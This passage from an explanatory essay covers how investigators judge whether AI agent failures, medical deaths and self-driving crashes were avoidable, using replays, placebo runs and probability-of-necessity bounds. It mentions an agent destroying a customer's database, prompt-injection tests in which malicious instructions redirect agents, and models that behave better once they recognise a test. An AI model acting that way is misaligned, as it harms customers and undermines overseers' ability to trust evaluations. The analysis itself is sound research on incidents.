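If r is 0.25, three reviews give a reliability of 0.5. It takes 12 reviews to reach 0.8, the level that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use for judging an individual death. Few AI incidents are likely to get 12 independent investigations.

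Disagreement also makes rare events look more common than they are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 deaths are truly preventable, and a reviewer recognises all 20 but also misjudges 5% of the other 980. The reviewer will report 69 preventable deaths, 49 of them wrongly. When Manaseki-Holland and colleagues corrected for disagreement statistically, the share of deaths that reviewers would call more likely than not preventable fell below 1%.

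Lucian Leape, who co-wrote the medical error report that Hayward and Hofer criticised, rejected their conclusion. In *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, Leape (2001) objected that only 62 of the 111 deaths were reviewed more than once and that the 0.5% figure was based on about seven patients. He also thought it indefensible to discount an error because the patient would soon have died anyway, and noted that the unadjusted 6% was close to the 8% in an earlier study he had worked on.

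Leape's ethical objection applies to the three-month condition, which changes what counts as a preventable death, but not to the correction for disagreement, which lowered the estimate even without that condition. The similarity between 6% and 8% is weak evidence, because two studies that use the same unreliable method can overestimate by similar amounts. His complaint about the small sample is fair, but a larger Canadian study found even less agreement. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (2017), Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues had four doctors review a summary of each of 480 deaths, and found a single-review reliability of 0.14. Their statistical model classed 8.4% of the deaths as possibly preventable, but even for those deaths, each doctor had a 50% chance of scoring preventability at 25 or less out of 100.

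Doctors reviewing medical records agree more on whether care injured a patient than on whether the injury was preventable. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee reviewed the same records twice, and agreement was good on injury but only fair on preventability. Reviewers can find evidence of an injury in the record, but they have to imagine the care that would have prevented it.

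There is much less evidence about AI incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 cases from the AI Incident Database. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act and 0.31 on the severity of the harm. These figures are rough because there were only 10 incidents, and nobody asked the reviewers whether the failures were avoidable. But incident reports usually describe severity, and it would be surprising if reviewers agreed more about what another system would have done.

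The same pilot tested whether language models could do the classifying. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, and after the researchers improved its instructions, it matched or exceeded the level of agreement between the two people. They developed those instructions on the same 10 incidents, so the result may not hold for others. A reviewer can also give the same wrong answer every time, and no record shows what would have happened with another system.

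### Knowing how it ended

Reviewers usually know the outcome before they start. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. A related effect, often called outcome bias, is judging a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. Kobewka and colleagues warn that their reviewers, who knew every patient had died, may have been too ready to blame an error.

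Manaseki-Holland and colleagues cite a 1991 *JAMA* experiment by Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney that measured how knowing the outcome affects judgments of care. The researchers took 21 cases in which anaesthesia had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, so that the care was identical but the injury was temporary in one version and permanent in the other. They asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points.

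A reviewer of an AI incident is in much the same position. Most replays of the invented deletion from the same record left the database intact, but a reviewer who knows that the database is gone may still find warning signs in that record. A simple precaution is to cut the agent's log off just before the failure, mix it with logs from sessions that ended harmlessly, and ask reviewers which ones look dangerous. This is harder to do with hospital notes.

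### Whether counterfactuals mislead investigators

Some safety researchers object to the method itself. Ruiz-Tagle, Lopez-Droguett and Groth (2022) summarise two of their objections in *A novel probabilistic approach to counterfactual reasoning in system safety*. One is that asking "but for what?" encourages investigators to reduce a complicated event to a single chain of causes and effects. The other is that investigators use the evidence to prove that someone broke a procedure, then stop looking for the reasons behind it. Official reports implied that Asiana Flight 214 would not have crashed but for a lack of pilot training, and that USAir Flight 1016 would not have crashed but for the crew's misjudgement of the weather.

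Such an account of the ship fire could correctly fault the engineer for reusing the gasket without explaining why the ship had no spares or why someone had altered the filter. A reader could easily treat the PocketOS agent's confession as a complete explanation, but it also leaves out why the token had so much power.

Defenders of counterfactuals answer that investigators need them to plan prevention. Serious accidents are rare, and waiting for enough of them to compare statistically would mean accepting more harm. Any recommendation after a single accident also relies on a claim about what would happen if something were different. Railway's new delay on deletions, for example, makes sense only if it would let customers recover data they would otherwise lose. Even methods that look at whole organisations, including the aviation method that Ezell and colleagues draw on, use but-for reasoning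 to connect causes.

Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues agree that the criticisms apply to informal but-for reasoning, but not that they apply to counterfactuals in general. Like a replay, their method estimates the probability of a different outcome, but it uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The investigator first uses evidence from the accident to update the background conditions, then changes one fact, such as whether a safety barrier worked, while keeping those conditions the same. The network then gives the probability that the accident would still have happened.

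The first step can change whether investigators judge a failure avoidable. In an invented case, an agent pays a fraudulent invoice, and investigators ask whether requiring a person's approval would have stopped it. Across all companies, 20% of approvers click through without reading and let 90% of bad payments pass, while careful approvers let 2% pass. An approval step would therefore stop about 80% of bad payments. But the logs show that staff at this company had ignored several earlier alerts, which raises the probability of a careless approver from 20% to 70%. The chance that approval would have stopped this payment is then only about 36%. Without those logs, the investigators would have had to rely on the 80% figure and would probably have called the payment avoidable.

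## Testing the claim by replaying the failure

If investigators still have the logs, the model version and a copy of the environment, they can rerun the situation with another system and see what it does.

For the invented agent that deleted a customer's database, investigators first restore the state just before the deletion. This state includes the files, the database, the agent's permissions and the text the model was working from (the system prompt, the request, its earlier messages and the results of its commands). They then change one thing, such as the model or an instruction, and run the system forward many times to estimate pC. A placebo replay from the same state gives pS.

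Without the placebo, investigators would credit a change with successes that would have happened anyway. Suppose the database survives in 75 of 100 runs with a warning added to the system prompt, and in 70 of 100 placebo runs. Investigators who saw only the first result would overestimate the warning's effect.

Small differences take many replays to detect. The previous version of the invented agent deleted the database in 20 of 100 replays, and the deployed model did so in 30 of 100. A 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points, so chance could explain it. Investigators would need about 290 replays of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of ten points. The best rival deleted the database five times, and 100 replays are enough to distinguish it from the deployed model, because the interval for their gap runs from about 15 to 35 points.

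*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source tool that can make five kinds of change. It can resample the model's decision, which serves as a placebo, or force a different action. It can also replace the result of a command, edit the agent's history, or swap in another model from a chosen step onwards. Investigators would use the model swap to test a rival, a retrained version or the previous version.

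Anyone replaying a failure also has to decide how far back to go. Rewinding to an early step redraws every later decision too, so even a harmless early step can seem to have caused the failure. Shah proposes finding the last step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference to the outcome, after which the failure was more or less settled. This method found the right step in a small artificial model with a known cause. In another, where two steps had to go wrong together, a second method gave them almost equal responsibility, 0.44 and 0.45. Shah did not validate either method on the failures of real agents.

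The starting point also affects the failure rate. Nearly every run may end in a deletion if investigators restore the invented agent after it has decided to delete the database, but very few may if they go back to the start of the maintenance job. Simulations of car crashes also require choosing a starting moment. A replay report should therefore give the starting point along with pS and pC.

### Why reading the transcript is not enough

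In many studies of agent failures, a person or language model reads the transcript of each finished run and labels it with a cause, without replaying the run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that such a label cannot separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. If an agent skips a check in most of its runs, a reviewer of the failed runs will keep finding skipped checks, whether or not they contributed to the failures.

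Pakhomov and Nijkamp take their own example from ActBench, a set of safety tests in which malicious instructions reach an agent through various channels. Among the runs in which the attack worked, 84.9% had received the instructions in a response from an online service. Since 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the instructions that way, the high share is not evidence that online services are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of task and attack, they estimated an odds ratio of 1.15 for services against local files, where 1 means no difference. The 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show that either channel was more dangerous.

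A method can also match the labels without reading the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), always naming the last step of a failed run matched 67% to 96% of the labels in three groups of runs from the paper's own collection. Most of those failures were agents giving up early, and the labelling rule put the decisive step at the point where they gave up. On one part of Who&When, an older benchmark, naming the last step was right only 12% of the time. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites the 67% to 96% figures more broadly, as a result on existing test suites.

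Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to look for a step after which the agent could no longer reach its goal. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures. For those 66, naming the last step did little better than chance. In the other 530, the agent could still have finished the task when it stopped, so no single action had made failure unavoidable.

### Scoring a repair by its results

Canale and Soulis replace the label with an experiment. In their benchmark, ReplayRCA, small models called workers do office jobs for a simulated online retailer, such as paying compensation for late deliveries. A program checks the final state of the accounts, stock and emails. When a worker fails, another model reads the whole transcript, chooses one step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the same worker continue alone.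 The score, which they call causal repair, is:

ρ = (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a_t)

In this formula, t is the chosen step, a′ is the replacement action and a_t is the worker's original action. Y_j is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails, and each sum covers k = 5 continuations. The second term is the placebo, which repeats the original action at the same step. Because a success rate is one minus a failure rate, the score equals pS − pC, with the corrected run as the comparison.

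The benchmark includes only failures that tend to repeat. The worker had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. Canale and Soulis then replayed each failed run five times from just before its first irreversible action, and kept the run if the worker succeeded at most once. This left 62 failures, with a mean spontaneous success rate of 3.5%.

The best of the 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the workers' success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the smallest gain was 32.3 points. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another. There were five failures that no model could repair.

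One control shows why the placebo is needed. The software picked a step at random and repeated the worker's own action, and the workers then succeeded 27.7% of the time. This was far more than the 3.5% found earlier, probably because many of the random steps came before the worker had gathered its information. The control scored −0.6 when measured against a placebo, but without one a useless diagnosis could have scored nearly 28 points.

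One worker failed a compensation job because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Seven models chose to replace the email at step 43 of 44. The worker then succeeded in all five runs, compared with one of five placebo runs, so each of these diagnoses scored 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42. The worker then failed all five runs but succeeded in three of five placebo runs, so that diagnosis scored −60. Five runs are too few to say much about a single case, but reviewers reading the two proposals might have found both plausible.

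A repair can prevent a failure without showing where it began. Canale and Soulis describe a worker that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment could work. An investigator asking whether the failure was avoidable can accept either repair as evidence, but one asking why it happened needs to know that the worker skipped the policy at step 5.

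The results come from one simulated business, and a single worker model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The selection rule would also have excluded the invented deletion, because the agent doesn't delete the database in 70% of placebo runs. ReplayRCA therefore covers failures that a system makes almost every time, and many incidents may be less consistent.

### Checking that the restored state is the real one

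A replay can also go wrong at the first step if the restored state differs from the original in a way nobody recorded. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tool calls sometimes failed at random. A fixed script replaced the language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. They stored 24 states, restored each one and compared what followed with the original run.

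The restored copies were byte-for-byte identical to the stored states, and five copies of the same state always behaved alike. But they diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of the 24 when 20% failed. They diverged because the stored state did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Programs usually generate this sequence with a formula from a starting value, called a seed. Without the position, the copies started the sequence again from the beginning, so their tool calls failed at different moments from those in the live run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, every copy matched the live run.

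Investigators who had compared the copies only with each other would have concluded that the replay was faithful. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run that was never interrupted. They found a different fault in a second environment, AppWorld. Restoring the database files there had no effect at first, and produced no error message, because the program was still using a copy in memory.

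These divergences never changed the final result, because the script repeated each failed call until it worked. A language model might try something else after a failed call, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test that. They showed that a restoration can fail without anyone noticing, but not how often this would change a verdict.

Exact repetition may be impossible with a commercial model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model on another company's servers, none of four comparable calls reproduced the same text, though all 34 did on a server they controlled. Estimating pS only requires restored runs to fail as often as live ones would, so the text need not be identical. Sharing a seed can even make the estimate worse. If all 100 replays start from the same point in the random sequence, the tools may fail at the same moments each time, and the estimate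 will reflect that one pattern of tool failures instead of the general rate.

Tools that affect the outside world need a substitute, because replaying a failure with the real ones could repeat the damage, such as deleting a live database. Shah's tool does not cover them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had a language model imitate the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. When the imitating model didn't have this help, the other model chose wrongly 11.6% of the time.

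### The chance that another model would have averted this failure

The difference pS − pC describes many runs, but the customer's database was lost in one. For that run, we want the probability that the comparison model would have left the database alone, given that the deployed model deleted it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity, the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a particular cause, given that both occurred.

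Suppose we could see what both models would have done in every run. Let a be the share of runs in which both delete the database, b the share in which only the deployed model does, and c the share in which only the comparison model does. Replays tell us two sums:

a + b = pS and a + c = pC

The customer's question is about b as a share of the deployed model's failures, or b/pS. Replays cannot measure b directly, because each run uses only one model, but they do limit it. The overlap, a, cannot be larger than pC, so b must be at least pS − pC, and it cannot be negative. At the other end, b cannot be larger than pS, or larger than 1 − pC, the share of runs in which the comparison model leaves the database alone. Dividing by pS gives:

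max(0, (pS − pC)/pS) ≤ b/pS ≤ min(1, (1 − pC)/pS)

For the previous version of the invented agent, pS is 0.30 and pC is 0.20, so the probability that this version would have averted the deletion is between 0.33 and 1. Tian and Pearl prove that no narrower range follows from these two rates alone. Their result requires that nothing affecting the outcome also influenced which model ran. Investigators can ensure this in a replay by assigning the model themselves.

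More replays would make the estimates of pS and pC more precise, but would not close this gap. The upper limit drops below 1 only if the two failure rates add up to more than 1. For a failure that occurs in 30% of runs, replays can therefore show that a comparison model would probably have helped, but almost never that it would not have.

When a failure nearly always repeats on replay, we can estimate within a much narrower range how often a correction would have prevented it. In ReplayRCA, the workers failed in about 95.5% of the placebo runs at the steps Grok 4.7 chose, and in 44.2% of the runs with its corrections. If we treat the 62 cases as one pool, the corrections would have prevented between 54% and 58% of the failures.

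Tian and Pearl also give an assumption, called monotonicity, under which the probability equals its lower limit. Here it means that the comparison model never deletes the database in a run where the deployed model would have left it alone, so c is zero. The probability that the previous version would have avoided the invented deletion is then exactly 0.33.

Monotonicity is fairly plausible for a confirmation step, which can block a deletion but has little opportunity to cause one. It is less safe to assume when the comparison is with a different model. In *TACIT-Switch* (2026), a system handed 254 household tasks in a text-based simulation from a cheap model to a stronger one partway through. Compared with letting the cheap model finish, this turned 113 failures into successes but two successes into failures. Chance may explain those two, since each model's output varies between runs, but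 monotonicity doesn't allow any new failures.

The median rival's two-point advantage doesn't determine how many of the deployed model's failures the rival would have averted. If the rival spared two databases that the deployed model destroyed, and destroyed no others, it would have averted 7% of those failures. If it spared 20 but destroyed 18 that the deployed model left intact, it would have averted 67%.

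Courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure to a hazard more than doubled the risk. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious, because when pS is more than twice pC, the lower limit on the probability that the cause was necessary is above one half. With pS at 0.30, the comparison model must have a failure rate below 0.15. The retrained version, at 0.12, meets this test, but the previous version does not. However, *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) points out that without monotonicity the probability can exceed 50% even when the risk has not doubled, so the previous version might still have averted the deletion.

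Information about the circumstances can narrow the range. Suppose a server times out in half of the replays. The deployed model deletes the database in 50% of the runs with a timeout and 10% of those without. The previous version deletes it in 10% of the runs with a timeout and 30% of those without. The overall rates are still 30% and 20%, but the lower limit rises from 0.33 to 0.67 because the previous version's higher failure rate without a timeout no longer offsets its lower rate with one. If the incident log shows that the server did time out, the investigators can restrict the comparison to runs with a timeout, and the lower limit becomes 0.80.

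### Two models share no random draw

"The same run" has no obvious meaning when a different model is running. In a drug trial, we can ask what would have happened to the same patient without the drug, but each language model makes its own random choices, and nothing pairs a particular choice by one model with a particular choice by the other.

If we treat the two models' choices as independent, the deployed model's failure gives no information about how the comparison model, the previous version, would have done. The previous version would then have averted the deletion with probability 1 − pC, or 0.80, compared with 0.33 under monotonicity. We cannot tell from the replays which assumption is right.

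Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, create the missing link by giving both models the same random numbers. A common way to draw a token is to add a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and choose the highest total:

next token = the t with the largest log p(t) + U(t)

Here p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and U(t) is random noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution. Each model has its own p(t), but both use the same U(t).

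This method has a property called counterfactual stability, which *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates with two tokens. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and the draw selects A. If the probabilities had been 0.7 and 0.3, the same noise would still have selected A, because A would have been more likely relative to B.

When only two answers are possible, this property produces monotonicity. Suppose each version of the invented agent chose between deleting and not deleting with a single token. With shared noise, the previous version would never delete when the deployed model did not. The deployed model alone would delete in 10% of runs, which is a third of its failures and gives 0.33 again. With independent noise, the deployed model alone would delete in 24% of runs and the previous version alone in 14%, so the gap would still be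 ten points.

With shared noise, Corvelo Benz and colleagues also needed up to 75% fewer samples to measure the difference between closely related models, because both models used the same random draws. Sharing the noise can change a ranking too. In an example with three models and two questions, the model that ranked last by average win rate under independent noise ranked first under shared noise.

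The method has serious limits when applied to an incident. It needs each model's token probabilities, which commercial developers often do not disclose, and in its basic form both models must use the same set of tokens. When two models were very different, Corvelo Benz and colleagues found almost no correlation between their scores, so sharing the noise made little difference. An agent's run also involves thousands of tokens. After the first difference, the two models are continuing different texts, and the shared noise becomes less and less relevant to whether either one deletes a database.

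Shared noise is also a convention. To apply it to a past failure, investigators would have to work out what noise could have produced the recorded text, then reuse it with the comparison model. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this always raises the probability of the token that appeared. The method therefore pushes the comparison model towards repeating the deployed model's words.

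The table applies these assumptions to the invented deletion, where pS is 0.30.

| Comparison model | pC | Probability averted, if monotonic | Probability averted, if independent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rival | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Best rival | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Deployed model with a confirmation step | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Version retrained without the suspect data | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1 |
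| Previous version | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 1 |

The choice of assumption barely affects the results for the confirmation step or the best rival, but it determines the conclusion for the median rival. An investigator who reported only the 0.72 would therefore mislead the customer.

### A state the other model might never have reached

When investigators swap in another model just before the failure, that model has to continue work it did not do. If it had done the task from the start, it might never have searched for the access key or ended up in that situation.

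Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts performance on real programming problems in *The Handoff Tax*. A cheap model began each task, and a stronger one took over partway through. With Anthropic's models, the cheap model solved 60.7% of the tasks alone and the stronger one solved 79.2% alone. When the stronger model took over with the full history, it solved 69.2%. With OpenAI's models, the corresponding figures were 58.7%, 83.7% and 67.5%. In both cases, the stronger model lost more than half of its advantage when it took over partway through.

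The estimate of how many failures the stronger model would have averted depends greatly on whether that model takes over midway or starts the task itself. For the Anthropic pair, the lower limit is 22% if it takes over midway and 47% if it starts the task. For the OpenAI pair, the corresponding limits are 21% and 61%.

The cheap model's transcript was part of the problem. When Ganz and colleagues removed it but kept the model's changes to the files, the stronger OpenAI model solved 79.7% of the tasks, close to its normal result. The stronger Anthropic model improved only to 72.4%.

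*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that models pick up working habits from a history they inherit. In a shopping task, a small model that normally typed short search queries wrote more detailed ones after reading a larger model's history. The larger model, given the small one's history, less often mentioned the budget or checked its work. Strong models generally did worse with a weak model's history than with a strong model's, even when the two histories contained the same successes and failures. A replay is therefore likely to understate how much better or worse the comparison model is than the model that failed.

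The effect may be smaller in ordinary conversation. To predict how often a newer model would misbehave after release, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had it write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations with an older model. Their worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the test environment differed from the real one. If the test environment had been perfect, the largest error from using the older model's conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is still enough to change the result of a test for whether a risk has doubled.

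Where to start the replay depends on the question. An investigator should start just before the failure to learn whether another model would have handled that moment better. A customer who wants to know whether another product would have saved the database should restart both models from the beginning of the job. If the failure is rare, restarting from the beginning takes far more runs, because most of them will never come near the dangerous situation.

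### Models that notice the test

The comparison model may also recognise the replay as a test and behave better than it would with a customer, which would make pC too low. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures this evaluation awareness by how often a model mentions being tested without prompting, and by how well it can tell tests from real use when asked.

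A swapped model has an extra clue, because another system wrote the earlier messages presented as its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of models' earlier answers and asked the models whether they had written the text. When the replacement went against its usual preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 spotted it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the method, and never disowned an unaltered answer. Models asked only to continue a conversation almost never mentioned the change. However, they often went back to their usual answer without comment, so a model's silence does not show that the replacement had no effect.

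Some of the clues came from the testing software. In one set-up, reloading a conversation added hidden formatting tags to the earlier messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason for its answer. Removing the tags changed how often it recognised the text as foreign.

Replays of real records are much harder to recognise as tests than purpose-built tests are. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the purpose-built tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at no more than 2.6 times the rate for real ones. In these replays, however, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, so the result is weak evidence about replays in which a model continues another model's conversations.

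A placebo replay does not cancel these errors, because the deployed model continues its own text while the comparison model continues text written by another model. Investigators can check for the problem by giving both models a neutral summary of the earlier work instead of the full history, and by running both from the start of the task where practical. If the gap between pS and pC changes a lot, the inherited history is affecting the result.

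## Comparing self-driving cars with an ideal human driver

Developers of self-driving cars replay failures, as investigators do with language-model agents, but they often compare the car with a hypothetical driver. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis, uses a simulated driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). A conflict is a situation that calls for urgent braking or swerving to prevent a collision. NIEON is never drunk, sleepy or distracted, and it is always looking at the danger. No human manages this all the time, so NIEON is a stricter comparison model than the average driver.

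Drivers can avoid crashes by staying out of conflicts, for example by slowing down where parked cars block the view, or by braking and swerving once a conflict has begun. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that NIEON represents only the emergency response. Until the conflict begins, the simulated driver does whatever Waymo's car did.

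### How NIEON responds to danger

Many driver models assume a fixed reaction time, but people react faster when danger develops quickly. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, fixed times often make human drivers look too slow in sudden conflicts and too fast in gradual ones. Waymo instead measures reaction time from the moment something violates the driver's expectations.

For each type of conflict, Waymo defines what the driver expects at first (say, that the car ahead will keep moving) and the surprising alternative (that it is braking hard). An analyst marks when evidence for the alternative began to appear and when it was complete. A statistical model, fitted to recordings of real driving, estimates a response time from the length of that interval. NIEON uses one estimate for each conflict, although real drivers' response times would vary.

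NIEON then brakes increasingly hard for about 0.28 seconds, until it is decelerating at 8.3 metres per second squared. Scanlon and colleagues based these limits on human crashes and near-crashes. They also simulated braking while swerving to the left or right, but excluded swerves that would leave the road or hit a fixed object.

### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo employees, tested the company's software against NIEON, starting with the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They obtained records for 92 crashes, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who would use the results. After exclusions, such as roads with speed limits above 45 mph, 72 crashes remained. The software could replace 91 of the drivers in those crashes, of whom 52 had started the conflict by doing something surprising and 39 were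 responding to someone else.

The software avoided all 52 crashes in the first role because it did not repeat the original driver's mistake. In the second role, it avoided 20 of the 39 without emergency action. In three others, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and the software could not have avoided the crash with or without emergency action. The remaining 16 needed emergency action, and only these allow a comparison with NIEON. Waymo's software avoided 12 of them and NIEON avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% compared with the original crashes, and NIEON reduced it by 84%.

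A difference of two crashes is weak evidence of a general advantage. The injury results are more consistent. The software did better in all six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid, mainly because it responded earlier. In three of the six, NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before impact. However, the simulations used only one reconstruction of each crash and mostly left out surrounding traffic. They also covered only conflicts that human drivers got into, and a self-driving car may get into others.

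In one of the 16 conflicts, NIEON did worse than the original human driver, who was travelling just below the speed limit when another car turned across the road. Waymo's software was travelling at the limit, so NIEON was too. Because of this small difference in speed, NIEON could not slow to below the original impact speed despite its perfect attention, and the estimated risk of serious injury was slightly higher than in the real crash.

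### The crash in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) drew on video for its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, on the side away from the Waymo car, and crossed quickly between that vehicle and the large SUV ahead of it. She reported minor injuries.

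In *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, Waymo said its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also said its "peer-reviewed model" showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo did not name the model, but the description matches NIEON.

This comparison does not show that hitting the child was avoidable, because the comparison model hit her too. If the failure is injuring her, the result favours Waymo's car, because an impact at the model's 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at the car's 6 mph. Both conclusions depend on the modelled driver approaching at the speed the car had chosen.

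We can roughly estimate how much that speed matters by assuming that the attentive driver took one second to respond and then braked as NIEON does. Waymo gave no response time in its post, so the one second is an assumption. Under these assumptions, a driver who approached at 17 mph and hit the girl at 14 mph must have been about 32 feet away when she appeared. The table keeps that distance fixed and changes the approach speed or the response time.

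| Approach speed | Response time | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 1.0 seconds | 14 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.8 seconds | 8 mph |
| 17 mph | 1.2 seconds | 17 mph |
| 15 mph | 1.0 seconds | 7 mph |
| 12 mph | 1.0 seconds | no contact; stops about 6 feet short |

An attentive human approaching at 12 mph would therefore have stopped in time. This calculation is simplified, because a slower car would have reached that spot later, when the girl might have been somewhere else. The 14 mph figure is also sensitive to the assumed response time. Making that time a fifth of a second shorter or longer changes the result to 8 mph or 17 mph, and Waymo gave no range.

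### Whether a careful driver would have been slower

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made this objection within days of the crash. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, he argued that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route, and would not have needed a panic stop. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

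NIEON cannot test Koopman's claim because it takes over too late to choose the car's speed. The simulation could start earlier, for instance as the car left the school, but NIEON has no rules for choosing a speed. Replays that swap language models partway through a task have the same problem of a late takeover.

The problem also affects NIEON's response time, which depends on what the driver expected. If an analyst assumes the driver expected a clear road, the surprise began when the girl emerged. But a driver who had just passed a school and could see a queue of parents' cars might already have been looking for children, and so would be less surprised and might brake sooner. Deciding what an attentive driver should have expected on that street is partly a judgment about how people ought to drive.

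A careful driver may go slower than the law requires, so the speed limit alone does not determine how fast an ideal driver would have gone. According to the NTSB, the crash happened where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. At 17 mph, the car would have covered that distance in under two seconds. It could have left the school zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently to 17, so its speed at the crash does not show that it had been speeding.

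The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is asking Koopman's question in an investigation it opened on 28 January. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it said it would examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the children present. The investigation also covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools and whether they obey speed limits there.

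NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story published in Claims Journal on 9 November, mentioned the January investigation but gave no outcome. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause either. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reported that the board had concluded the car did not behave recklessly, but the board's preliminary account contains no such conclusion.

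The Reuters story was about a separate NHTSA inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Some of the company's cars had passed school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix by November 2025, but most of the incidents under review happened later. In Austin, Texas, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. If a car hit a child after passing a bus illegally, a comparison with NIEON would take the decision to pass as given, so it could show only whether an attentive human would have braked better from that position.

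### A reference driver that looks ahead

In 2026, Waymo and Delft University of Technology published a more ambitious reference driver called ReD, which Waymo (2026) describes as a model of a "careful and competent" human. The company says ReD can represent how such a driver anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict, a capability needed to meet Koopman's objection.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated driver that predicts many possible paths for another vehicle and judges its own plan against them. It favors plans that keep its speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh braking or steering, and leave enough room to stop. The model initially assumes that other drivers will follow the rules, but stops assuming this once somebody breaks them.

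The driver does not make a completely new plan at every moment. Instead, it accumulates surprise:

E_t = E_{t−1} + λε_t

Here ε_t measures how far the expected results of the current plan fall short of the best possible results, and λ sets how quickly that shortfall adds up. When the total, E, reaches 1, the driver makes a new plan, which happens sooner for a severe threat than for a mild one. Unlike NIEON, which carries out one set response, this driver can brake, see how the situation develops, and then swerve.

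Schumann and colleagues tested the model in three situations: a car ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane, and a car turns into the driver's path without giving way. They adjusted the model's settings by hand to match human behaviour in the first two situations and kept the same settings for the third. In the third, the model's typical response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. This is good evidence that the model can predict human emergency responses in a situation it was not fitted to.

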